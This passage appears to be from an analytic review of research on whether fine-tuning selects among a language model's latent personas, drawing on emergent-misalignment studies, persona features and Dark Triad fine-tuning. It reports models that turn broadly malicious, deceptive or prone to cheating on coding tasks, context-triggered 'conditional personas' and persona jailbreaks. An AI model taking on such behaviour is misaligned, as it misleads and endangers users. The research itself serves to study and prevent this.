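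The result also depends on which other personas are in the population. Suppose a careless but well-meaning programmer who writes insecure code 30 per cent of the time has 10 per cent of the weight, leaving 88 per cent for the careful one. After two unrequested examples, the careless persona has about 64 per cent of the weight and the malicious one 35 per cent. A forecast that left out careless programmers would greatly overstate the danger at this point. After ten examples, however, the malicious persona would have 97 per cent, because it is the most likely to write insecure code ten times in a row.

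Such calculations can be done without assuming that the model contains literal characters. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) divides a model's output into a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, and treats the model as better aligned when the ill-behaved one has less weight. This division alone doesn't show that the model contains a malicious character whose other behaviour we could predict.

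Some evidence suggests that language models weigh examples in a prompt roughly like this. If each example doubles the odds on a persona that starts at 2 per cent, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, reaching 14 per cent after three examples, 57 per cent after six and 91 per cent after nine. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports such curves in tests with five kinds of persona. But fine-tuning might change what a persona is like in later conversations, which a prompt can't do.

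### Is fine-tuning a form of conditioning?

Marks and colleagues call the strongest version of the hypothesis the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. As a formal claim, it says that a model trained on requests x₁ to xₙ with replies y₁ to yₙ will write

p′(text) = Σ p′(persona) × p(text | persona),

where p′(persona) ∝ p(persona) × Π p(yⱼ | xⱼ, persona).

Here Π means multiplying the probabilities for all the examples. The claim is that training doesn't change p(text | persona), which is why that factor has no prime. If this is true, training only selects among personas, and the between-persona slope is the right one to use. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly interprets fine-tuning as revising what the model represents about the kind of author who produced the data.

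Reinforcement learning seems at first to support the view. In this kind of training, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, known as a KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result of such training is

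p′(text) ∝ p(text) × exp(score / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the score in place of the evidence.

However, the formula reweights texts, while the population argument needs training to reweight personas. Suppose a candid persona and a flatterer start with equal weight. The candid persona is truthful in 90 per cent of replies and the flatterer in 20 per cent. The score favours truthful replies by a factor of four. Applying the formula to each reply and summing by persona gives these figures.

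| | Weight before | Weight after | Truthful before | Truthful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid persona | 50% | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Flatterer | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Whole model | | | 55% | 83% |

The candid persona gains weight, but each persona also becomes more truthful. By the Price equation, selection accounts for 14 points of the 28-point rise, and change within the personas accounts for the other 14. The flatterer now tells the truth half the time but has acquired none of the candid persona's other traits. So even ideal training of this kind, which is exactly Bayesian at the level of texts, can get half its effect from coaching personas rather than selecting among them.

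Selection between personas accounts for more of the effect of training when texts are longer. If one persona writes five replies in a conversation and the developer scores each one, the differences between personas accumulate while the change within each persona stays the same. The candid persona's weight rises to more than 98 per cent, and selection accounts for about 34 points of a 42-point rise. This suggests that training on long episodes with a consistent speaker would act more through selection, as hiring does, than training on single short answers would.

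The formula also describes only the ideal end point of training. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best strategy is to write the single highest-scoring text every time, which leaves no meaningful population. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same distance from the original model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view doesn't yet explain some regularities in how scores rise during training.

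If training only selected among personas, the slope from a trained behaviour to an untrained one would depend on the personas and the examples, but not on the engineering. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a partial test. They trained five models to give dangerous advice on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often the models then gave dangerous advice on another, such as home repairs. They placed each rate on a bell curve, so that 16 per cent becomes −1, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes +1, and fitted a straight line:

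Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic),

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the bell curve and β is now the slope.

For medicine and home repairs, one line fitted all five models with an R² of 0.97. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. This is what we would expect from selection, since weaker training would shift less weight towards the same personas. The line also gave useful forecasts for models not used to fit it, although the forecasts were much better for flattery (median R² of 0.94) than for dangerous advice (median R² of 0.67).

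The slope did depend on which layers the researchers trained. It was 0.63 when they trained only three early layers and 0.37 when they trained three late ones. Suppose dangerous advice starts at 16 per cent on both topics and training raises it to 50 per cent on medicine. On home repairs, the rate would rise to about 36 per cent with the steeper slope and 26 per cent with the shallower one. The starting models and the examples were the same, so a slope measured across personas beforehand could not have predicted both results. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference. The test concerns one behaviour across topics, which is a much easier case than two different traits such as honesty and kindness.

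### What the inference needs

The selection derivation assumed a straight-line relation and examples that bear on kindness only through honesty. To use human data in it, a developer needs five more conditions:

1. The relevant correlations, and the slopes that go with them, are the same in people and in the model's personas.
2. Training reweights the personas without altering them.
3. The behaviour that the developer wants lies within the range of the population.
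4. The tests measure the same traits in personas as in people.
5. Training selects one persona for all contexts.

The slopes can differ because some traits go together in the personas but not in people, as when GPT-4's invented characters combined extraversion with psychopathy. They can also differ even when the correlations are the same. If honesty and kindness correlate at 0.5 in both populations, but kindness varies half as much among the personas, an increase in honesty brings half as much extra kindness as the human data suggest.

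Training may change the personas themselves as well as their weights. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) found that personas answered the same questions much less consistently after fine-tuning on insecure code. Consistency also fell, though by less, after fine-tuning on secure code. If training changes the personas, slopes measured beforehand may not describe the personas that exist afterwards.

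The range of personas at the start matters because Bayes' rule multiplies weights, so a persona that starts with no weight ends with none, however strong the evidence. Marks and colleagues list several traits that developers may want but that seldom appear in fiction, including comfort with being turned off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. They suggest adding characters with these traits to the pre-training text. Human surveys don't help with these traits either, since, for example, no respondent has had copies of themselves to coordinate with.

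A milder failure occurs when few people in the population are near the target. Perhaps kindness rises with honesty only up to one standard deviation above average honesty. If a developer shifted a model's weight from personas of average honesty to personas two standard deviations higher, a slope of 0.3 from the middle of the population would predict a 0.6 gain in kindness, but the actual gain would be 0.3. This error may be especially likely for default assistants, because they lie near the edge of the persona map described earlier.

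The tests must satisfy measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues write this as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), which means that answers (x) depend on the level of the trait (w) but not on the group (v). It can fail when we compare people with a model that tends to agree with everything, or when we compare a model before and after training. Training might teach a model to describe itself as kind without changing how it treats anyone, much as the coached participants reported changes that their friends could barely see. Olaru and colleagues used a version of this condition to check whether all parts of a trait had changed together, and developers could run the same check on a model.

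The condition about contexts fails if a model learns to use different personas in different situations. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could use Alice for most questions and switch to Bob for the Olympics. Switching would give the user a false impression even though neither persona lied. Human data on which traits correlate with dishonesty would be relevant only to the lying Alice.

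How far a behaviour spreads across contexts can also depend on the context in which the model learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins in every answer, under each of 15 standing instructions, producing 120 trained models. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to appear under the other instructions too. The less an instruction left the model's internal activity resembling its default state, the less the behaviour learned under it tended to spread, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models. A developer who trains honesty under an unusual instruction may therefore select an honest persona for that instruction alone, and the Assistant that most users meet may hardly change.

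The population argument replaces the assumption of ergodicity with conditions about the model and how it learns. Predicting the effects of training from differences between people still requires assumptions, but these are easier to test than the equivalent assumptions about people, because a developer can copy a model, train the copies in different ways and measure the same personas before and after.

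## Does fine-tuning act like choosing a different persona?

The population argument works only if training mostly selects among a model's existing personas. Researchers can test this by training a model on one narrow behaviour, measuring what else changes, and looking inside the model for signs of a new character. Most of these experiments concern emergent misalignment.

### The insecure-code experiment

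Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the replies didn't mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

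Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control data sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The educational control is more informative because the model learned to write the same insecure code, and only the apparent reason for writing it changed.

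Persona selection explains both results. As in the earlier calculation with two programmers, insecure code is evidence of malice only if nobody requested it.

The same reasoning applies to behaviour that isn't malicious. Marks and colleagues describe models that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. The two behaviours have little in common except that a nineteenth-century writer might show both. Damage to a model's safety training would not explain why one led to the other.

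Inoculation prompting uses the idea behind the educational control as a safety method. When training data may contain bad behaviour, developers add an instruction that requests or permits it. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, rather than for real bullying.

### Personas tied to a context

Models that pass the usual tests after such training can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the educational experiment with GPT-4.1. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompts mentioned preparing materials for a class and "legitimate purposes". A version trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either kind of prompt. The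 effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent.

If code written on request is no evidence of malice, the educational training should not have made a malicious persona more likely in any context. Perhaps the model gave some probability to the stated purpose being false, which would make the examples some evidence of malice. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in response to certain cues.

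Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the standing instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Unlike the original model, the trained model also gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, including one to be maximally truth-seeking. Seeking the truth does not call for a malicious character, so the trained behaviour may have returned merely because there was an instruction in the same position as the one used in training.

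A small amount of ordinary conversation in the training data can also confine the misalignment to one context. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent helpful chats gave misaligned answers to ordinary prompts less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but did so 25 per cent of the time when the researchers asked for each answer in the form of a Python template.

Misaligned models can also recover faster than strict Bayesian selection would allow. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that became misaligned after training on insecure code. After further training on 120 examples of secure code, its measured misalignment was zero. With the probabilities used earlier for the careful and malicious programmers, those 120 examples would cancel only about 21 of the thousands of insecure ones. Fine-tuning may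 change which persona a model writes as, but it doesn't add up the evidence as the formula requires.

### Features of a bad character

Researchers have also looked for the new persona inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on pre-training text because they expected the important features to form during pre-training. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to give wrong answers on one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, and looked for features that had become more active.

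From 2.1 million features, OpenAI took 1,000 whose activity had increased after fine-tuning and tested each by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. A feature they named "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. OpenAI found that the feature responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a wartime pilot joking about firing on a crowd and a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction.

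These results show that a feature associated with bad characters can cause the misaligned behaviour, but not that the feature represents the full set of traits such a character would have.

Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment without giving the model bad answers to copy. They trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only scores for answers it wrote itself. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

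One of their results is harder to reconcile with human data. Wrong answers in mathematics and science produced about as much misalignment as wrong health advice, yet people who are bad at mathematics aren't known to be especially immoral. This is possibly because GPT-4o can already answer such questions correctly, so wrong answers suggest deceit more than ignorance. If so, a developer would have to work out which trait the examples reveal before looking up what correlates with it.

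Runjin Chen and colleagues found similar directions, called persona vectors, by comparing a model's activations when told to be evil and when told to be kind. They also found vectors for flattery and for making things up. Marks and colleagues point out that prompts and training data both move a model along these vectors. A prompt can't change the model's parameters, so this overlap is some evidence that training also brings out characters the model can already write as.

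Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested whether a character learned in fine-tuning generalises more readily than a mistake does. They trained two open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on answers to everyday questions about subjects such as health and careers. Openly evil answers caused strong misalignment across subjects, whereas wrong answers caused almost none. However, the evil answers had an advantage in this comparison because they already displayed the malice that the tests measured. The result for wrong answers also differs from OpenAI's, which suggests that emergent misalignment is harder to produce in some models. Su and colleagues also found that evil behaviour rose with activity along the evil persona vector, but they did not intervene on the vector to test whether it caused the behaviour.

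### Where the features come from

If fine-tuning selects personas learned in pre-training, the features it strengthens should respond to recognisable characters in pre-training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for such text (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They trained four open models on subtly harmful advice, which made 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers misaligned. They then identified features that had become more active. One feature in Gemma 3 27B responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering the model with that feature alone made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, whereas randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

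The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 such features. They found text about villains from fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. The developers of the four models haven't published their pre-training data, so the researchers searched a similar public collection. Their search can therefore show what kind of text activates a feature, but not which text created it.

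Training on the documents themselves didn't reliably make the models misaligned. The strongest result was 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, and nearly a third of all answers in that case were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that another model wrote, using the documents as inspiration, produced up to 10.8 per cent misaligned answers, with 5 per cent incoherent. In Gemma 3 27B, the highest misalignment rate from this second method was 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for questions and answers based on random documents at the same training settings.

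Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant role. A villainous answer to a user's question is evidence that the Assistant is a villain, whereas a web page about a villain is not. Their results fit this idea, but the generated answers also differ from web pages in style and format, and either difference could have made them more effective as training data.

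The features also represent more than one kind of villain. The three strongest in Gemma 2 9B produced, respectively, megalomania, rigid views about gender and calls for mass mobilisation. To predict what else fine-tuning will change, a developer would need to know which kind of villain the training examples suggest.

### Removing a persona during training

The most direct intervention comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf ran the model on identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the differences in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker.

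Nadaf used these differences to find a small set of directions, called a subspace, for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, extreme sports and programming. The four subspaces had an average overlap score of 0.51, compared with 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.0008 for random ones. So the model represented recklessness in a similar way across the four subjects before any harmful fine-tuning.

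Blocking these directions in the model's activations while training it on bad advice reduced the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

This is strong causal evidence, but with the persona directions blocked, the model also failed to learn the bad advice. The block may have prevented it from writing as any bad character, or from learning the harmful task at all. Blocking the directions only after training removed about a third of the misalignment, so the trained behaviour may have other causes too.

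The study also failed to reproduce the result of the educational control. Among Nadaf's own fine-tuned models, those trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. The stated reason for writing the code measurably affected the first step of training but not the final behaviour.

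The directions come from a post-trained model, and Nadaf didn't look for them in the base model. They also partly overlap with the direction that represents the Assistant. The persona selection hypothesis requires that pre-training created them, but post-training may have created them instead.

### Training changes the other personas too

Even if training selects a persona, it may also change the other personas. Costa and Vicente tested this by comparing the original GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code. Each model played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values as each one. It rated every item ten times per character on a scale from 0 to 5.

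The characters became more extreme after training on insecure code, with the spread between their average ratings rising by 70 per cent on average. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19 to 73 per cent after training on insecure code, and to 48 per cent after training on secure code.

Individual characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measured repeatability as one divided by the typical variation between repeated answers. It fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code (four times as much variation) and 60 per cent after training on secure code (two and a half times as much). Fine-tuning itself, even on harmless code, therefore caused most of the loss in consistency.

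None of the models lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o still looked up numbers in a table without error, so the models hadn't simply become less capable. A Big Five questionnaire gave similar results in GPT-4o, with the spread rising 88 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code and 1 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code.

Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, meaning that the model gets worse at keeping its characters distinct and consistent. The spread between characters can increase during such a collapse, because people who choose only 0 or 5 can differ greatly in their scores while expressing fewer degrees of opinion. The activations of one Qwen model also suggest collapse. In its final layer, the differences among 1,000 characters occupied about 10 per cent fewer effective dimensions than in the original model.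 Averaged over all layers, however, the change was only half a percentage point larger than after training on secure code.

The misaligned Assistant's own answers don't look like a villain's either. Without a role to play, most of the models trained on insecure code rated care and fairness highly, along with the other moral values, whereas the original models rated care and fairness low when playing toxic characters. None of the villains tested could account for the misaligned Assistant's answers, though a different one might have matched better.

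These changes are a problem for any forecast that treats personas as fixed. The tour guide now gives different answers, and gives them less consistently, so if training gives the tour guide more weight, the model won't necessarily show more of the tour guide's original traits. In the Price equation, the second sum, which covers changes within personas, is no longer zero.

The slope between two traits can also change. Suppose honesty and kindness correlate at 0.3 and are equally spread out, so a one-point rise in honesty goes with a 0.3-point rise in kindness. If training increases the spread of honesty by 70 per cent but doesn't change the correlation or the spread of kindness, the slope falls to about 0.18. If both spreads increase equally, the slope stays at 0.3. A developer can't use measurements made before training to tell which will happen.

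The damage depends on the training data and settings. With gentler settings and three other harmful data sets, the spread rose by only 4 to 16 per cent, and some increases were within the margin of error. Repeatability fell by 38 to 47 per cent, compared with 26 per cent after training on good medical advice. Gentle training may leave the personas stable enough for a rough forecast, but the developer would need to remeasure them.

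### Could it happen without personas?

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning's broad effects are a by-product of optimization. Fine-tuning adjusts whatever parameters make the training answers more likely, and some of those parameters also affect answers to unrelated questions. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything about who is writing.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer the most detailed evidence for such an account. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how close its activations on 822 ordinary user prompts were to its activations on the harmful training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored the harmfulness of its answers. Prompts closer to the training prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Harmfulness and distance correlated at −0.73 on average across 12 combinations of model and data set, compared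 with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relation was strongest, so they overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of any single answer.

When Li and colleagues changed the format of the training examples but kept the content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment was nearly the same after training on medical advice as after training on financial advice, but training on insecure code produced an unrelated direction.

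Finally, they compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. The instructed models' harmfulness didn't depend on distance from the training data in the same way, which they take as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't switch a model to an evil persona. But under the instruction, the correlation between harmfulness and distance ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, and in one model it was almost the same as after fine-tuning. An instruction to be evil also applies to every question, whereas fine-tuning may select a persona mainly for prompts like those in the training data, as Dubiński and colleagues found.

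The table sets out what each account predicts in its simplest form.

| Test | If the model infers a persona | If breadth is a by-product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users request the insecure code for a good reason | Little broad misalignment | About as much as without the request | Almost none in GPT-4o, but no reduction in Nadaf's model |
| Researchers block the persona directions during training | Broad misalignment disappears | It develops by other routes | It disappears, but so does the trained behaviour |
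| Researchers spread the same amount of bad data over four subjects | More misalignment, because the evidence is more varied | No more than the separate effects combined | A small increase in an indirect measure, and no clear increase in the model's answers |
| Test prompts differ in their similarity to the training data | Similar misalignment everywhere | More on similar prompts | More on similar prompts |

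Neither account alone fits every row, and some of Nadaf's measurements suggest that both processes operate. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push they shared. Harmless chat pushed the model that way even more strongly than insecure code did, so most of this early movement had nothing to do with a bad author.

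The two accounts may also address different questions. Distance from the training data helps predict which prompts will produce harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on faulty car advice should suggest robbing a bank. A persona can explain that, because someone who gives treacherous advice on one subject might do so on another. Relatedly, Anna Soligo and colleagues propose that general misalignment is easier for models to learn than misalignment in one subject only. This doesn't explain why a model has such a general tendency to draw on, though personas are one possible reason.

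*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models trained on thirteen data sets and also finds that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. This is evidence against the idea that every bad data set selects the same evil persona. Fine-tuning could still be selecting among several bad personas, or the misbehavior could be a by-product of training that differs between data sets.

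Costa and Vicente propose an experiment to help separate selection from damage to the personas. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its characters' questionnaire answers unchanged. If the Assistant still became broadly misaligned, selection could produce the effect without persona-model collapse. If it didn't, the changes to the personas might be part of the cause, and correlations measured before training would be a poor way to predict the misalignment.

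## Do human trait correlations predict which behaviours change together?

A developer can test the population argument without knowing what happens inside a model during fine-tuning. If honesty correlates more strongly with kindness than with patience in people, honesty training should raise a model's kindness more than its patience. Nobody seems to have checked such predictions against the effects of training across many trait pairs, but several studies have done parts of this work.

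### Good and bad character in people

In 2018, the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that malevolent traits share a common core, which they called the dark factor. It is a tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, and to hold beliefs that justify doing so. They studied nine traits, including spitefulness, sadism and psychopathy, and found that people who scored high on one tended to score high on the others. *Behind the Screen* (2024) notes that the Big Five don't capture the darker traits well, so surveys limited to the Big Five would miss much of this pattern.

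If the dark factor were the only reason these traits go together, the correlation between any two of them would be

r(A, B) = λ(A) × λ(B),

where λ is a trait's loading on the factor. Two traits with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.56, and two with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 would correlate at 0.32. If a model's personas had the same structure, training on a trait near the core should affect the other dark traits more than training on a trait at the edge.

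Good traits go together too. In 2014, Taya Cohen and colleagues found that employees who were honest, prone to guilt and self-controlled did less harm at work than others, according to both their own and their co-workers' reports.

Most correlations in this field are modest. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai collected hundreds of them in 2016 and found a median of about 0.19. At that strength, raising one trait by a standard deviation should raise the other by about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a study needs many measurements to tell a good forecast from a poor one.

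Scores on two questionnaires also tend to correlate more strongly with each other than with behaviour. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave 318 people questionnaires on empathy and on the Dark Triad of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). 277 of them also completed tasks, including one in which they could earn more by lying to another player. A regression predicted psychopathy scores fairly well, with an R² of 0.54 for participants not used to fit it. It used only age, gender and two scales from the empathy questionnaire, and the task results did not improve its predictions. The regression for narcissism did use lying, but its predictions for new participants were slightly worse than predicting the average score for everyone.

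Language models can have a similar gap between self-report and behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the internal directions that change how a model describes its risk-taking are separate from those that change the risks it takes. Human questionnaire data might therefore predict a model's questionnaire answers but not its behaviour.

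### Training on beneficial traits

The largest experiment on the spread of good behaviour comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious risks and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). A language model then wrote conversations that tested these traits in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical trial the assistant cited earlier is real, and the grader rewards the assistant for plainly retracting a claim it can't verify.

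The researchers trained one model with ordinary reinforcement learning and a second with the same amount of computation but with 5 per cent of the data replaced by the new conversations. They compared the two on 53 tests that they had not built for this purpose, including tests of deception, sabotage, medical advice and cheating on coding tasks. The second model did better on 44, or 83 per cent, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

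In another run, all the new conversations were about health. The resulting model outscored the ordinary one on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5 to 66.3 per cent. A run that left out health and science conversations also improved performance on health tests.

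The improvement came from the rewards rather than the subject matter. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the ten tests they checked.

Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday chat. The researchers therefore also compared the two models on questions that both had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measured the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on the other 13 was 0.06. Two of those 13, on scheming and on deception in written reasoning, showed essentially no change. The gains were also smaller on the 16 tests built from real users' conversations, averaging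 3.6 points, though the model improved on 14 of them.

This is strong evidence that good behaviour can spread from one subject to another, but weaker evidence about how it spreads from one trait to another. The health run restricted the topic but not the traits, so a model rewarded for honesty about medicine may simply have become more honest about code. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that several of their tests may depend on a single tendency towards honesty.

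They also measured how alignment scores correlate across 13 OpenAI models, in effect treating each model as a person. Across 33 tests, the average correlation was 0.107. This was above the range expected by chance (−0.019 to 0.029), but it fell to 0.063 after they accounted for each model's capability. So a model that does well on one alignment test is only slightly more likely to do well on another, yet the training improved scores on most of the tests. Training on fifteen traits at once could produce this broad improvement even if each trait affected only a few tests.

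The trait-trained model also improved on graduate-level science questions, from 71.5 to 76.2 per cent, and on a software engineering test, from 23.4 to 30.5 per cent. This would be hard to forecast from human data, since people who are honest and fair aren't noticeably better at physics. Perhaps the rewards taught the model to check its work, which helps with both physics and honesty.

### Training on dark traits

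Lulla and colleagues come closer to comparing people and models trait by trait. They fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on the most extreme answer to each item in questionnaires about Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy. The data sets were tiny, with as few as 36 items. They also trained versions on all three traits together or on the opposite answers, for a total of 56 fine-tuned models.

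The researchers then tested the models with a different Dark Triad questionnaire that shared no items with the training data. The table shows how far average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose above those of the original models.

| Trait in training | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +1.70 | +0.95 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +1.42 | +0.79 |
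| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.20 | +1.04 |

Each kind of training raised all three traits. The second row is almost exactly 0.83 times the first, so on this questionnaire, a model trained to be psychopathic resembled a slightly milder version of one trained to be Machiavellian.

These figures can be turned into the correlations that the population argument would need to explain them. If training only selects among personas and the relations between traits are straight lines, the rise in psychopathy per point of Machiavellianism is

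r × SD(psychopathy) / SD(Machiavellianism),

where SD is the standard deviation across personas. Training in the other direction swaps the two standard deviations, so multiplying the two slopes gives r². Machiavellian training raised psychopathy by 1.70/1.49, or 1.14 points per point, and psychopathic training raised Machiavellianism by 1.23/1.42, or 0.87. Their product is 0.99, so r would also be about 0.99. The same calculation gives about 0.80 for narcissism with psychopathy and 0.81 for narcissism with Machiavellianism.

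In people, Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlate at roughly 0.6, and narcissism correlates with each of them at 0.3 to 0.4. Machiavellianism and psychopathy are also the most strongly correlated pair in models, but all three correlations are much stronger in models than in people. With only three pairs, the strongest one would match by chance a third of the time.

Lulla and colleagues compare the models' patterns with people's mainly by eye, and some of the matches are weak. Narcissistic training produced the most self-serving lies, 1.62 out of a possible 3, and lying was associated with narcissism in the human sample. But psychopathic training produced only 0.09 fewer lies, and repeated tests of the same kind of model typically differed by about 0.8. This match also depends on the human regression that could not predict narcissism in new participants.

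The human and model results also differ on willingness to cause harm for a greater good. In people, it helped to predict Machiavellianism but not psychopathy or narcissism. In models, agreement with such harm rose from 49.6 per cent to 71.2 after training on Machiavellianism, 70.6 after psychopathy and 67.5 after narcissism. The human result comes from a regression, which can drop a predictor that overlaps with others, so this willingness may still correlate with psychopathy and narcissism in people. But training on any of the three traits seems to have made the models worse in much the same way.

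### Direction, size and pattern

Almost any theory predicts that desirable traits will rise together. Personas might share them, human raters might have rewarded them together, or the words for them might appear in similar sentences. If human data predicts only the direction of a change, it is therefore weak evidence for the population argument. It would be stronger evidence if it also predicted how large the changes are and which pairs of traits change most.

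In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models a persona, then tried to reverse it by planting questions and answers about personality in the user's message. Their figures let us compare the direction of trait correlations separately from their size. The table compares the correlations they observed while changing extraversion with those from a meta-analysis of 144,117 people, and lists the pairs from the strongest human correlation to the weakest.

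| Pair of traits | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and agreeableness | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Openness and extraversion | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | −0.43 | −0.71 |
| Extraversion and neuroticism | −0.36 | −0.88 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | −0.36 | −0.87 |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | 0.26 | 0.64 |
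| Openness and agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Openness and conscientiousness | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Openness and neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.96 |

All ten signs match, and the two columns correlate at 0.92, but this agreement comes entirely from the signs. When the minus signs are removed, the correlation falls to −0.14. The weakest relation in people is the strongest in the models. A simple rule that desirable traits go together, with neuroticism as the only undesirable one, is enough to predict every sign.

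The same caution applies to the high R² values from Liu and colleagues' comparison of simulated and real people, because some of that agreement may also come from signs. Sandhan and colleagues changed only extraversion, which weakens their figures because any traits that changed with it would correlate strongly with each other, whatever their usual relation.

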